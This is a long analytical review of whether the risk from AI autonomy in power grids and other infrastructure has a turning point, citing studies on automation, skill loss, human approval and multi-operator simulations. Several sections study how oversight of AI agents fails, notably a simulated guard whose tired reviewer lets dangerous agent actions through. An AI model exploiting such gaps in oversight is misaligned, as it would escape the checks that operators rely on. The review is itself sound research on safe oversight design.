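Much writing on AI risk describes risk as rising with autonomy, without identifying a threshold. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, conclude that risks to people increase as users give up more control. They reviewed research, industry surveys and products, grouped their findings under 14 values, and judged how each value fares across five levels of agent, from a simple text processor to a system that writes and runs its own code. They judged that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, while efficiency and helpfulness bring both benefits and risks. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) repeats the claim about rising risk in its review of earlier work. Gipiškis and colleagues give a more formal reason: systems at higher levels have all the risks of lower levels and some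 new ones.

Having more kinds of risk doesn't necessarily increase the total risk, though. Protective relays add a new kind of failure to a power grid, because a relay may open when it shouldn't. Nobody would remove them, because they make other failures far less frequent.

A second problem is that these accounts don't compare the risks of autonomy with the risks of the alternative. Mitchell and colleagues note that robots could spare people from defusing bombs or working in hazardous plants, but do not subtract this benefit from the safety risks. For a power grid, the alternative to an autonomous system is a tired person handling hundreds of alarms, who also makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that requiring human approval is often impractical, that human error can add to the risk, and that people tend to trust automated advice more than they should.

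The claim that risk simply rises with autonomy is more convincing where the worst outcome is enormous. With k = 10,000, the turning point in the invented example is at 0.06 and autonomy never reduces the loss by more than about 4%, so the claim is approximately true. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with a case of this kind, a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people cross-checked other warning systems. They think semi-autonomous systems offer the better balance of risk and benefit, which is compatible with a turning point somewhere in the middle.

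### Could better systems remove the turning point?

The opposite view is that a turning point is a defect of immature technology. On the invented curve, k depends on roughly the same factors that Srivastava and Sah multiply together. A more capable model fails less often, safeguards such as interlocks and quick human override stop more of the remaining failures, and looser coupling limits how far the rest spread. If engineers halve k from 150 to 75, the turning point moves from 0.47 to 0.67 and the break-even point disappears. Halving k again moves the turning point to 0.94, and a third halving removes it.

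The case for autonomy also gets stronger if the job becomes harder for people. Stewart and colleagues warned that grids may become too complex for human operators. If routine losses without AI were 200 rather than 100, the turning point for k = 150 would again be 0.67, even though the AI was no better.

But an operator who has halved the failure rate may then connect its system to a neighbouring network, so that each failure does twice the damage and k returns to 150. Whether better AI removes the turning point depends on whether failures become rarer faster than operators widen the system's action space and tighten the coupling. This depends partly on how operators behave, so testing the model alone cannot settle it.

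Some researchers go further and argue that capability itself can cause systemic risk. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) attributes the added risk to AI's strength and efficiency. Financial institutions try to maximise profit in normal times and to survive in a crisis. If AI is better at finding the best strategy, it will also be better at finding strategies that destabilise the market, such as selling before everyone else does. This seems right when the systems compete. It probably applies to electricity trading, but much less to a controller that adjusts the voltage of one owner's transformers.

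Sharma and Pursiainen raise a different objection, which is that AI handles variation resembling its training data, but cascades and crises bring conditions that nobody modelled, and more advanced technology does not remove that kind of surprise. They base this on the literature on crises and have not measured it. They also describe how stress and too much information degrade human decisions in a crisis, and they accept full automation for tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds. So even if surprise never goes away, it produces a turning point only where people cope with it better than the AI would.

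### Average loss and the worst one per cent

So far "risk" has meant expected loss, which treats a thousand small outages and one huge one as equal if they cause the same total loss. Regulators of critical infrastructure usually care more about the huge one. Expected loss in the tail, here the average loss in the worst 1% of years, reflects this concern. Insurers and banks use versions of it under names such as conditional tail expectation.

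One measure can have a turning point when the other has none. When k = 30, expected loss falls all the way to full autonomy. Suppose that a widespread failure causes a loss of 3,000 and happens in any given year with probability 0.01·a³. At full autonomy, 99 years in 100 have no loss and one has a loss of 3,000, so the average is still 30, but the average over the worst 1% of years is 3,000. At lower levels of autonomy, a fraction a³ of the worst 1% of years contain a widespread failure, so the expected loss in those years is 100(1 − a) + 3,000·a³.

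| Level of autonomy, a | Average loss over all years | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 425 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 |

The network should have full autonomy if the measure is average loss, but for tail loss the turning point is at about 0.11 and the break-even point at about 0.18. Both columns describe the same system, so two experts who agree on every fact could still disagree on whether autonomy has gone too far. A claim about a threshold can be tested only if it is clear which loss it refers to.

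In a simple model, control can make the most extreme cascades worse without changing the average cascade size. *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013) describes a network in which each point has three neighbours and can hold two grains of sand, which represent load. Grains land on the network one at a time. A third grain makes a point topple and send one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Each grain that moves has a small chance, say 5%, of vanishing.

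In the long run, as many grains vanish as arrive. Each drop adds one grain and each toppling loses 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 on average, so there must be about 6.7 topplings per drop whatever the controller does. The controller can only change how often a drop lands on a full point and starts a cascade. If 99% of drops do, the average cascade has about 6.7 topplings. If only 5% do, the quiet periods are much longer, but the average cascade has about 133 topplings, because load that small cascades would have released stays in the network until a large one releases it.

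Noël and colleagues then assumed that cost grows faster than the size of a cascade, as it would if a big disaster overwhelmed repair crews. In many settings, the cheapest policy was to allow some small cascades rather than avoid them all or trigger them constantly. The model's controller isn't an AI, and its sandpile differs from a power grid, whose owners can build new lines. The model still gives reason to worry that a system which is very good at preventing small failures may be making a large one more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) also reports a "calm before the storm" in simulated markets. Everyday volatility was similar across settings, but tail losses were much larger when AI trading was more concentrated.

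### Why operating records reveal little about the tail

Running the system at full autonomy for 20 years without a widespread failure would give an operator only weak evidence that k is 30 rather than 150. If k = 30, such a failure has a 1% chance each year, and the probability of none in 20 years is 82%. If k = 150, the annual chance is 5% and the probability is 36%. A record without failures is therefore only a little over twice as likely with the lower k, and the operator must still decide without knowing whether the expected loss is 30 or 150 a year. To be 95% confident that the annual chance is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 years without a failure.

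An operator could pool its record with those of others. Thirty operators with ten incident-free years each have 300 years in total. But pooling works only if their failures would be independent. If they all use the same model, a single hidden fault could affect all of them in the same week, and their 300 years might be little better as evidence than ten. An operator that replaces its model every year also never has more than one year of experience with the version it is running, and has to assume that the old record still applies to the new one.

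AI that learns from operating data faces the same shortage. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that a financial crisis occurs about once every 43 years and notes that the available data come from the centre of the distribution of outcomes. An AI trained on these data will learn little about crises, even though the financial system generates terabytes of data each day.

Even the average loss from blackouts is hard to estimate, because very large blackouts are rare but can contribute much of it. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues found in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* that the frequency of large blackouts in North America appears to follow a power law, which means that frequency falls by the same factor each time size increases tenfold. If that factor is ten, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW contribute as much to the average loss as those between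 100 and 1,000 MW. A record too short to include any of the larger ones would then miss half of the loss from the two groups combined.

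## What human supervisors can do as autonomy rises

Large failures are rare, so they seldom appear in an operator's records and its staff get little practice at handling them. A person who supervises a reliable system may go years without taking over from it, and then have to do so in a crisis. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial process control. She argued that designers automate because they see people as unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

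Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge observed that many supervisors of her day had once run their plants by hand, so the plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who answers an alarm has to build the same picture while the plant is already in trouble. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

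If she was right, each failure of the automation does more harm as autonomy rises, even if failures become no more frequent. That could produce a turning point, depending on how quickly the harm grows. In her paper, she reasons from examples and does not measure that growth.

### Experiments with more and less automation

The main attempt to measure it is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), which pooled 18 experiments in which people did the same task with at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it covered a later stage of the work or reached a higher level within a stage. The experiments used different tasks and measures, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of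 +1 means that the result always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

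More automation helped while it was working but did harm when it stopped. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. With more automation, awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average decline was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test.

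The harm was greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the step from the second to the third of the four stages described earlier. In the six experiments that compared versions on either side of that step, the score for performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the system as they do so. However, judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments tested a complete breakdown, so −0.90 is the average of two numbers.

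If this finding holds, some of the harm begins before a system has any authority to act. A control-room assistant that recommends switching orders has already taken over the choice of action, although it can't operate a breaker. The share of actions taken without approval would still be zero, but the operator might already be less ready to work without the assistant.

The meta-analysis does not identify a turning point. Its authors conclude that each increase in automation seems to trade better routine performance for worse performance after a failure, and they doubt that a medium level is best in general. Where total risk is lowest depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that, with software that only analyses, a disturbance on the grid costs $6,000 when the software works and $12,000 when it fails. With software that also chooses the action, the costs are $4,000 and $40,000. If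 p is the probability of failure, the two arrangements cost the same when

6,000(1 − p) + 12,000p = 4,000(1 − p) + 40,000p,

which gives p = 1/15. Below that failure rate, the software that chooses is safer on average, even though its failures cost more than three times as much. Rankings cannot supply the dollar figures, so the 18 experiments leave open which side of the line a real control room is on.

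### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four show little sign of the trade-off. This is a good reason for caution but weak evidence that the trade-off is absent among experts. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, has a result for a return to manual work, and it found that automation had no effect on anything it measured, including routine performance.

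Jamieson and Skraaning had better data, from four studies in full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms, which they reanalysed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one of the studies, from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half of its reactor power while operators watched and stepped in after failures. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of what the plant was doing, compared with 127 in which they had not. They had specialists examine the 17 and concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

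Another of the studies, from 1998, is relevant to whether anyone can rank real work by its degree of automation. Specialists had classed six scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long each automatic device acted and how often people intervened. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

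The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The participants worked alone and didn't have to use the software. The slides reporting the study describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so their level of expertise is unclear.

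The second test, which used licensed crews, is the more important one. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the crews' awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews handled failures equally well at every level of automation, and their workload did not change.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The crews had to handle a valve that failed to close, while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults is unlikely to make them worse at it. A proper test, they argued, would have withdrawn the software or had it suggest a wrong step. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's state matters without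 knowing whether the valve is open.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment, with only eight crews in each condition, might have missed a real difference, and that it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings too little weight. They accepted that it was still unclear whether the effect holds for experts in complex plants. The two groups have since argued about what should count as an automation failure in such experiments.

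Their results may conflict less than the titles suggest. A grid operator has to prepare for lines that trip while the software works and for failures of the software itself. The nuclear experiment suggests that automation does little harm to how people handle the first kind of problem. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports a similar result from a simulation of railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Neither result provides much evidence about how people cope when the software fails, which is the case Bainbridge had in mind.

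Operators with lower situation awareness don't necessarily perform much worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, finds only a moderate link between awareness and performance. An experiment that measures awareness alone therefore can't show how well an operator would handle taking over control.

### Skill loss with AI

Experiments lasting a few hours can show that people lose track of a process, but not that they lose a skill over years. Recent studies of AI assistance address skill more directly, but none of those described here tested people who run infrastructure.

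*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments on people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of them had an AI assistant that already held the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

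Part of the gap may have come from how the researchers screened participants. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass with the assistant's help. A second experiment, with 667 people, therefore used a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank, with assistant users solving 71% of the final problems and people who had worked alone solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison may partly reflect what kind of person asks for answers.

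These sessions took about 15 minutes, and people's pay did not depend on getting answers right. The results show that people who hand over a task get less practice at it, but not that a trained operator forgets how to restore a grid. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. That experiment was also short, and its AI assistant was simulated.

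The closest thing to evidence from professionals comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, which check the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one such growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, even though they were still using the skill. But only 19 doctors took part, there was no randomised comparison group, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly, nor did the detection of advanced ones, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

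*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which surveys this research, concludes that the recent experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and no worse afterwards. The evidence so far supports only the claim that people who let AI do a task for them are often less good at it immediately afterwards. Researchers do not yet know whether this effect adds up over years or whether it occurs in people with long training. For infrastructure, the effect on highly trained people may matter less than it seems, because today's experts will retire and their successors may never do the work by hand.

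### How many approvals a person can give

A utility can keep a human in the loop to approve an AI agent's actions. This asks less of a person than taking over does, but careful approval still takes attention, which is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a guard, a program that lets some of an agent's proposed actions through to the system it works on and escalates the rest to a human reviewer.

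Turan compiled 125 actions that a programming agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raised the escalation rate.

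The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. After 65 reviews, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five, and stays at that level.

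A dangerous action can therefore get through because the guard never escalated it, or because it reached a tired reviewer. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. With C = 25, the reviewer is certain to stop a dangerous action that comes up after 25 reviews, but the chance drops to 60% if the guard also escalates 20 harmless actions before it.

| Reviews before tiring, C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
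|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With each reviewer in the simulation, danger fell as the agent went from asking about every action to acting alone on 36% of its proposals (28% with the most durable reviewer), then rose as it acted alone on more. The results support some autonomy over none, but they also suggest that an operator with better reviewers should allow less of it.

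Even at its safest settings, the guard let many dangerous actions through because it was poor at telling them from safe ones. To catch every dangerous action on this list, it would have had to escalate nearly everything. Escalating actions to a reviewer who catches one in five dangerous ones can still be better than letting them all pass.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the fatigue curve, which is assumed and not fitted to real reviewers. In the formula, load only accumulates, so the reviewer never recovers during a break or hands over to the next shift. Real people also make mistakes when fresh, which would let still more unsafe actions through. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all its results come from the same 125 actions. The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, and the cautious one called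 45 actions safe while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The simulation does establish that requiring approval for everything is safest only if reviewers do not tire much, which has to be checked in each control room.

Turan limits the argument to decisions with no objective answer. Infrastructure may be easier to supervise than programming in this respect, because a simulator can often determine whether opening a line would overload neighbouring lines, and fatigue doesn't affect its results. If software rejects the actions that fail such a test, people can focus on questions the simulator can't settle, such as whether its model of the network is up to date.

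The capacity C is also unlikely to stay constant. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who has to review security alerts while also tracking nearby vessels. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded waters, where an intrusion would do the most damage. Power grid operators probably face a similar problem, because a storm brings hundreds of alarms just when a restoration system would be proposing the most actions. An escalation rate that suits a quiet week could be far too high during a storm.

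Conklin and colleagues suggest estimating the operator's load from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of contacts nearby. As load rises, the system would handle more of the low-value alerts by itself and show people only the most serious ones. The proposal is untested, and it would give the AI more to decide when conditions are least familiar. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that it could also train people to approve whatever they see, so they would keep a record of everything the system handled alone and require people to review a sample of cases regardless of load.

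### Whether there is time to intervene

Alert, skilled supervisors still can't prevent a harm that is over before they act. For a supervisor who watches a system that acts by itself, the condition is

T_notice + T_diagnose + T_act < T_harm,

where the first three terms are the time the person takes to notice a problem, work out what is wrong and correct it, and T_harm is the time before the damage is done. A short circuit that relays clear in a tenth of a second fails this test with any human supervisor, which is why nobody proposes one.

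With slower harms, whether a supervisor can intervene in time can depend on how closely they have been following the system. Suppose an AI system reroutes power and overloads a line, which will sag into a tree in 12 minutes. A supervisor who has followed the system's decisions might notice the problem in one minute, diagnose it in four and act in two, keeping the line in service with five minutes to spare. A supervisor who was busy with something else might need 15 minutes for the diagnosis alone, by which time the line would have failed. If the system had instead mismanaged the pumps that fill a reservoir with eight hours of supply, either supervisor would have had time to act.

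Average response times can mislead. A supervisor who usually takes seven minutes but needs more than 12 one time in ten will lose the line that time, likely when the alarms are most confusing.

Greater autonomy can lengthen the time people need to respond, because they take longer to diagnose problems if they lose track of what the system is doing. It can also shorten the time before harm occurs, and leave more to undo, if the system acts faster or over a wider area. A controller that acts every four seconds will have taken another 105 actions by the time a supervisor finishes a seven-minute response. For a particular function, there may be a threshold of autonomy beyond which people are usually too late and a human supervisor provides little protection, even if formally in charge. Engineers could estimate both times in a simulator with real crews.

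Skill also affects the inequality. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept that people relearn a lapsed skill much faster than they first learned it, but point out that an emergency may not leave enough time to relearn it. A refresher course that restores an operator's competence within a week doesn't help when the control room has ten minutes to respond. They also propose a threshold of disuse, similar to a tipping point, beyond which people find it hard to resume a task at all. They present this threshold as a theoretical claim for others to test.

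When a person must approve each action in advance, a wrong action does no harm while they think, but the original disturbance continues, so its speed determines how long they can take. If demand has to fall within 30 seconds to prevent a collapse, a two-minute approval makes even a correct action too late. Reconnecting lines after a blackout allows more time, but the delays add up. In the earlier example with 30 reconnections in an hour, two minutes of thought before each would double the length of the blackout for the last customers. An operator might well accept this, because one wrong reconnection could shut down everything restored so far.

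### When human intervention makes results worse

A supervisor who intervenes in time may still make the wrong decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate, while the combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks.

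Approving or rejecting an AI system's proposals is a decision task, so the result seriously challenges the assumption that a human check can only add safety. It does not settle the question for infrastructure, because the experiments mostly measured average accuracy on ordinary cases, while the main reason to keep a person in a grid control room is to catch the rare case that the system handles disastrously. Later studies cited by Conklin and colleagues, including one from 2026, found that team performance depends more on whether people know when to rely on the automation than on how accurate it is. The gains from combining people and machines are largest in complex, uncertain tasks where the two make different mistakes.

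The effect of a supervisor comes down to five quantities. Let e be the share of the AI's actions that are wrong, d the probability that the person stops a wrong action, and f the probability that the person stops a right one. If a wrong action costs M and a wrongly blocked one costs W, supervision reduces the expected loss when

e × d × M > (1 − e) × f × W.

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are wrong, and the supervisor stops 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. The supervisor prevents 80 mistakes and makes 198. Supervision is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of its actions are wrong, the supervisor prevents eight mistakes and makes about 200, and a wrong action has to do about 25 times as much harm for supervision to be worthwhile.

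As AI gets more reliable, the case for approving every action depends increasingly on how bad the remaining errors are. Approval could become unnecessary for small voltage adjustments but might still be justified for reconnecting a large part of a city during a restoration, even at a very low error rate. The example also assumes that the supervisor doesn't get worse at spotting errors as they become rarer. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt this, since a person who sees one wrong proposal in a thousand gets little practice at recognising them.

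### Stopping the system and running without it

When people say that humans remain in control of an automated system, they may mean that someone can stop it (override) or that someone can run the service without it (fallback). An operator can have override without fallback, and this is more likely the longer the system has worked well.

Override can be as simple as a switch, but fallback requires enough people who know the job to run the network at the slower manual pace. They also need instruments that show the state of the network without relying on the system that has just been stopped. Suppose the restoration system in the earlier example starts to behave strangely after 15 of its 30 reconnections. A supervisor can stop it in a second, but someone then has to know which breakers are closed, how much power the running stations can supply and which district can safely be reconnected next.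 If nobody does, half of the customers will remain without power, and the rest will depend on a grid that no one is balancing.

Poor fallback also weakens override, because it increases the expected loss from stopping the system. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is about to lose 400 MW of restored load, an expected loss of 40 MW. If a trained crew could carry on by hand with an expected loss of 10 MW, the supervisor should stop the system. If the crew has left and stopping means an expected loss of 60 MW, the supervisor should let it run, even though the stop button and the authority to press it are unchanged.

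Stopping is the better choice when the chance of disaster exceeds 60/400, or 15%, without the crew, or 10/400, or 2.5%, with it. A supervisor with no crew to fall back on should therefore tolerate a chance of disaster six times as high before stopping the system.

Instead of falling back on manual work, an operator can return to conventional control software, fixed settings or a smaller service that is easier to run, such as supplying hospitals and water pumps first. This weakens the argument about lost skill, because a utility with good simpler automation in reserve needs fewer manual experts. But the reserve has to stay in working order, and an operator whose AI works well has a reason to stop paying for it. Hydro-Québec can switch back to a forecast that does not depend on AI, but only until it retires its older forecasting models. After that, it could still reject an AI forecast that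 looked wrong, but it would need another way to schedule its power stations.

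## How many AI-run operators can make a network less stable

A utility can train its crews and keep older software in reserve, and still lose supply because of something a neighbouring utility did. Each operator's decisions change the conditions that others on the grid face. Risk could therefore depend on what share of operators use AI, as well as on how much authority any one AI system has. If AI makes each operator steadier, the grid might become steadier as more of them adopt it. But the AI systems could also interfere with each other, or all fail for the same reason.

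### Evidence that AI makes grids steadier

In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, AI that managed heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. AI that moved flexible electricity use, such as running washing machines, to cheaper hours improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand, but hardly affected prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

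The full study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), concludes that AI on the customer's side of the meter strengthens energy security. The researchers found no such evidence for AI on the grid's side, though they think their method may have missed it. Combining several applications did not always help. The researchers assessed risks separately, with a taxonomy and a discussion exercise, so the modelled gains do not account for the harm AI failures could cause.

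There is more direct evidence about AI that acts on the network itself. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to adjust the admittance of power lines, which is how easily they carry current. They used a simplified model of the UK grid with 54 buses and 114 lines, and removed, one at a time, the 105 lines whose loss would not split the grid in two. After each fault, the controller could make one set of adjustments. They measured how far the frequency at different points strayed from the grid's average over the next ten seconds, roughly the time before operators would send new instructions to power stations.

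The controller reduced these fluctuations by about 53% on average. The measure uses squared frequencies, so the typical swing shrank by closer to a third. Most of the reduction came from severe faults. In one mild case the controller slightly increased the fluctuations, but they stayed far below a dangerous level. After every fault, the power flows also settled closer to their original pattern than without the controller.

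The controller intervened sparingly because of how it was trained. Park and colleagues rewarded it for stabilizing the grid but reduced the reward for each line it adjusted. When they made this penalty smaller, it intervened too much even after mild faults. They also trained a version that could adjust only five lines, and it achieved most of the possible benefit.

The study covers only single faults, so it does not show how the controller would perform in a cascade with several lines already out. Park and colleagues have not tested it on a full-scale grid or fully validated it with existing dispatch systems. The study also uses one controller with one aim for the whole grid, so it cannot show what would happen if 20 companies each ran their own.

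### RAND's simulation of AI spreading through a grid

In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated operators who share a grid but decide separately. The result mentioned earlier, that performance declined as more operators had AI, comes from this simulation. Their model, adapted from Wang and colleagues (2020), has two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, decide how much demand to take on.

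In simplified notation, the payoffs are

generator i: −C_i(P_i) − λ|M|

aggregator i: B_i(P_i) − λ|M|

where P_i is the power that the operator produces or takes, C_i is its cost, B_i is its benefit, and M is the mismatch between supply and demand across the whole grid. The penalty λ is large enough that nobody can ignore a mismatch. The welfare of the grid is

W = Σ B_i(P_i) − Σ C_i(P_i) − λ|M|.

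If one operator changes its power while the others keep theirs constant, its own payoff and W change by the same amount. An operator that increases its own payoff this way therefore also helps the grid. This differs from the financial models described earlier, in which institutions gain by selling before everyone else does.

Each run has 1,000 steps. In each step, some operators lose their communication link at random, and the computer picks one operator to reconsider its action. If that operator still has its link, it chooses action a with probability

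Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′)),

where u(a) is the payoff from that action and the sum covers every action on the operator's menu. Better actions are more likely, but a bad one always has some chance. The higher T is, the more reliably the operator picks the best.

In the main experiment, AI changes only which actions an operator considers. Operators with AI weigh every possible action, while the others weigh only those near their current one. Tapia and colleagues justify this limit by assuming that people can't evaluate every option and prefer to avoid large changes. They gave AI to one, three, six, ten and twelve operators of each type, and ran the simulation 50 times at each level. They also tested it with six generators alone and six aggregators alone.

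With one AI-enabled operator of each type, the grid moved slowly towards its best state, where W is close to zero. With a few more, it reached that state sooner and was fairly stable. With wide adoption, it improved even faster, but a growing number of runs then left the best state and moved towards a much worse one, where W was about −4.5 million. The same two states appeared when RAND reran the original model. In that model, runs occasionally recovered after they began to decline, but never after they reached the lower state. When only one type of operator had AI, the grid improved very slowly, and the type made little difference.

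### Why wide adoption led to worse states

Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to operators occasionally choosing badly when they have many options. Suppose an operator's best output is 50 megawatts (MW) and it is already producing that amount. Its payoff drops by one for every megawatt it moves away, and T is 0.2. Without AI, it can choose from 48 to 52 MW, so it can be off by at most 2 MW. With AI, it can choose any whole number of megawatts from 0 to 100. It usually stays near 50, but about one choice in 50 is off by at least 20 MW.

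A jump of that size happens about twice in a run if AI-enabled operators take 100 of the 1,000 turns, and about 12 times if they take 600. Neighbours without AI can offset only 2 MW per turn, so they need at least ten turns to offset one jump, and another may come before they finish.

An AI-enabled neighbour could offset the whole 20 MW in one turn, but Tapia and colleagues give several reasons why wider adoption might not speed up recovery. The next operator may be of the wrong type to compensate, the model's constraints may prevent the necessary correction, or the operator may make a further mistake. They leave open whether operators with narrow menus help because their own errors are small or because they slow everyone else down. RAND's public summary gives a different explanation, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves of those with it. In the simulation,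 however, operators don't have to interpret each other's moves, and those without AI can't move far enough to offset the moves of those with it.

Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages that AI might bring:

- more frequent turns to act
- half the chance of losing the communication link
- a higher T, which makes the best action more likely

None of these produced the same decline, and in each case runs rose fairly quickly to a stable state. However, the researchers changed one advantage at a time, so every operator in these tests had a narrow menu of moves. The results suggest that speed does no harm when each move is small, but they do not show what speed would do with a wide menu.

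The AI in the main experiment saw more options than other operators but chose among them no more carefully, which seems an odd description of a capable system. In the invented example, doubling T to 0.4 cuts the share of jumps of 20 MW or more from about 2% to 0.04%. An AI with both more options and better judgement might cause no noticeable decline, but the paper includes no results for that combination.

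When the researchers restricted AI-enabled operators to actions near their current one, the runs became stable again. W settled at about −970,000, much better than the −4.5 million of the worse state. But with low adoption and wide menus, W had averaged about −15,000 or −16,000, so the restricted grid ended about 60 times as far from zero. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider but still limited menu might do as well as low adoption or better.

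In this simulation, loss was lower when a few operators had wide menus than when none did, but it rose again when many did.

### How far to trust the simulation

RAND could not fully reproduce the model it started from. Like Wang and colleagues, RAND found a stable outcome far from zero, at the −4.5 million level, but it also found a better state near zero that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Tapia and colleagues suggest that self-interested operators may naturally settle into the lower state, or that the difference may come from their own starting conditions and parameters. If the better state appears only because of how RAND set up its version, the fall from that state is also specific to RAND's version.

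In the original model, every operator weighs every action, so RAND's rerun is equivalent to every operator adopting a wide menu of actions. Some of its runs also fell to the worse state, which fits the main result, but the rerun isn't an independent check because it uses the same code.

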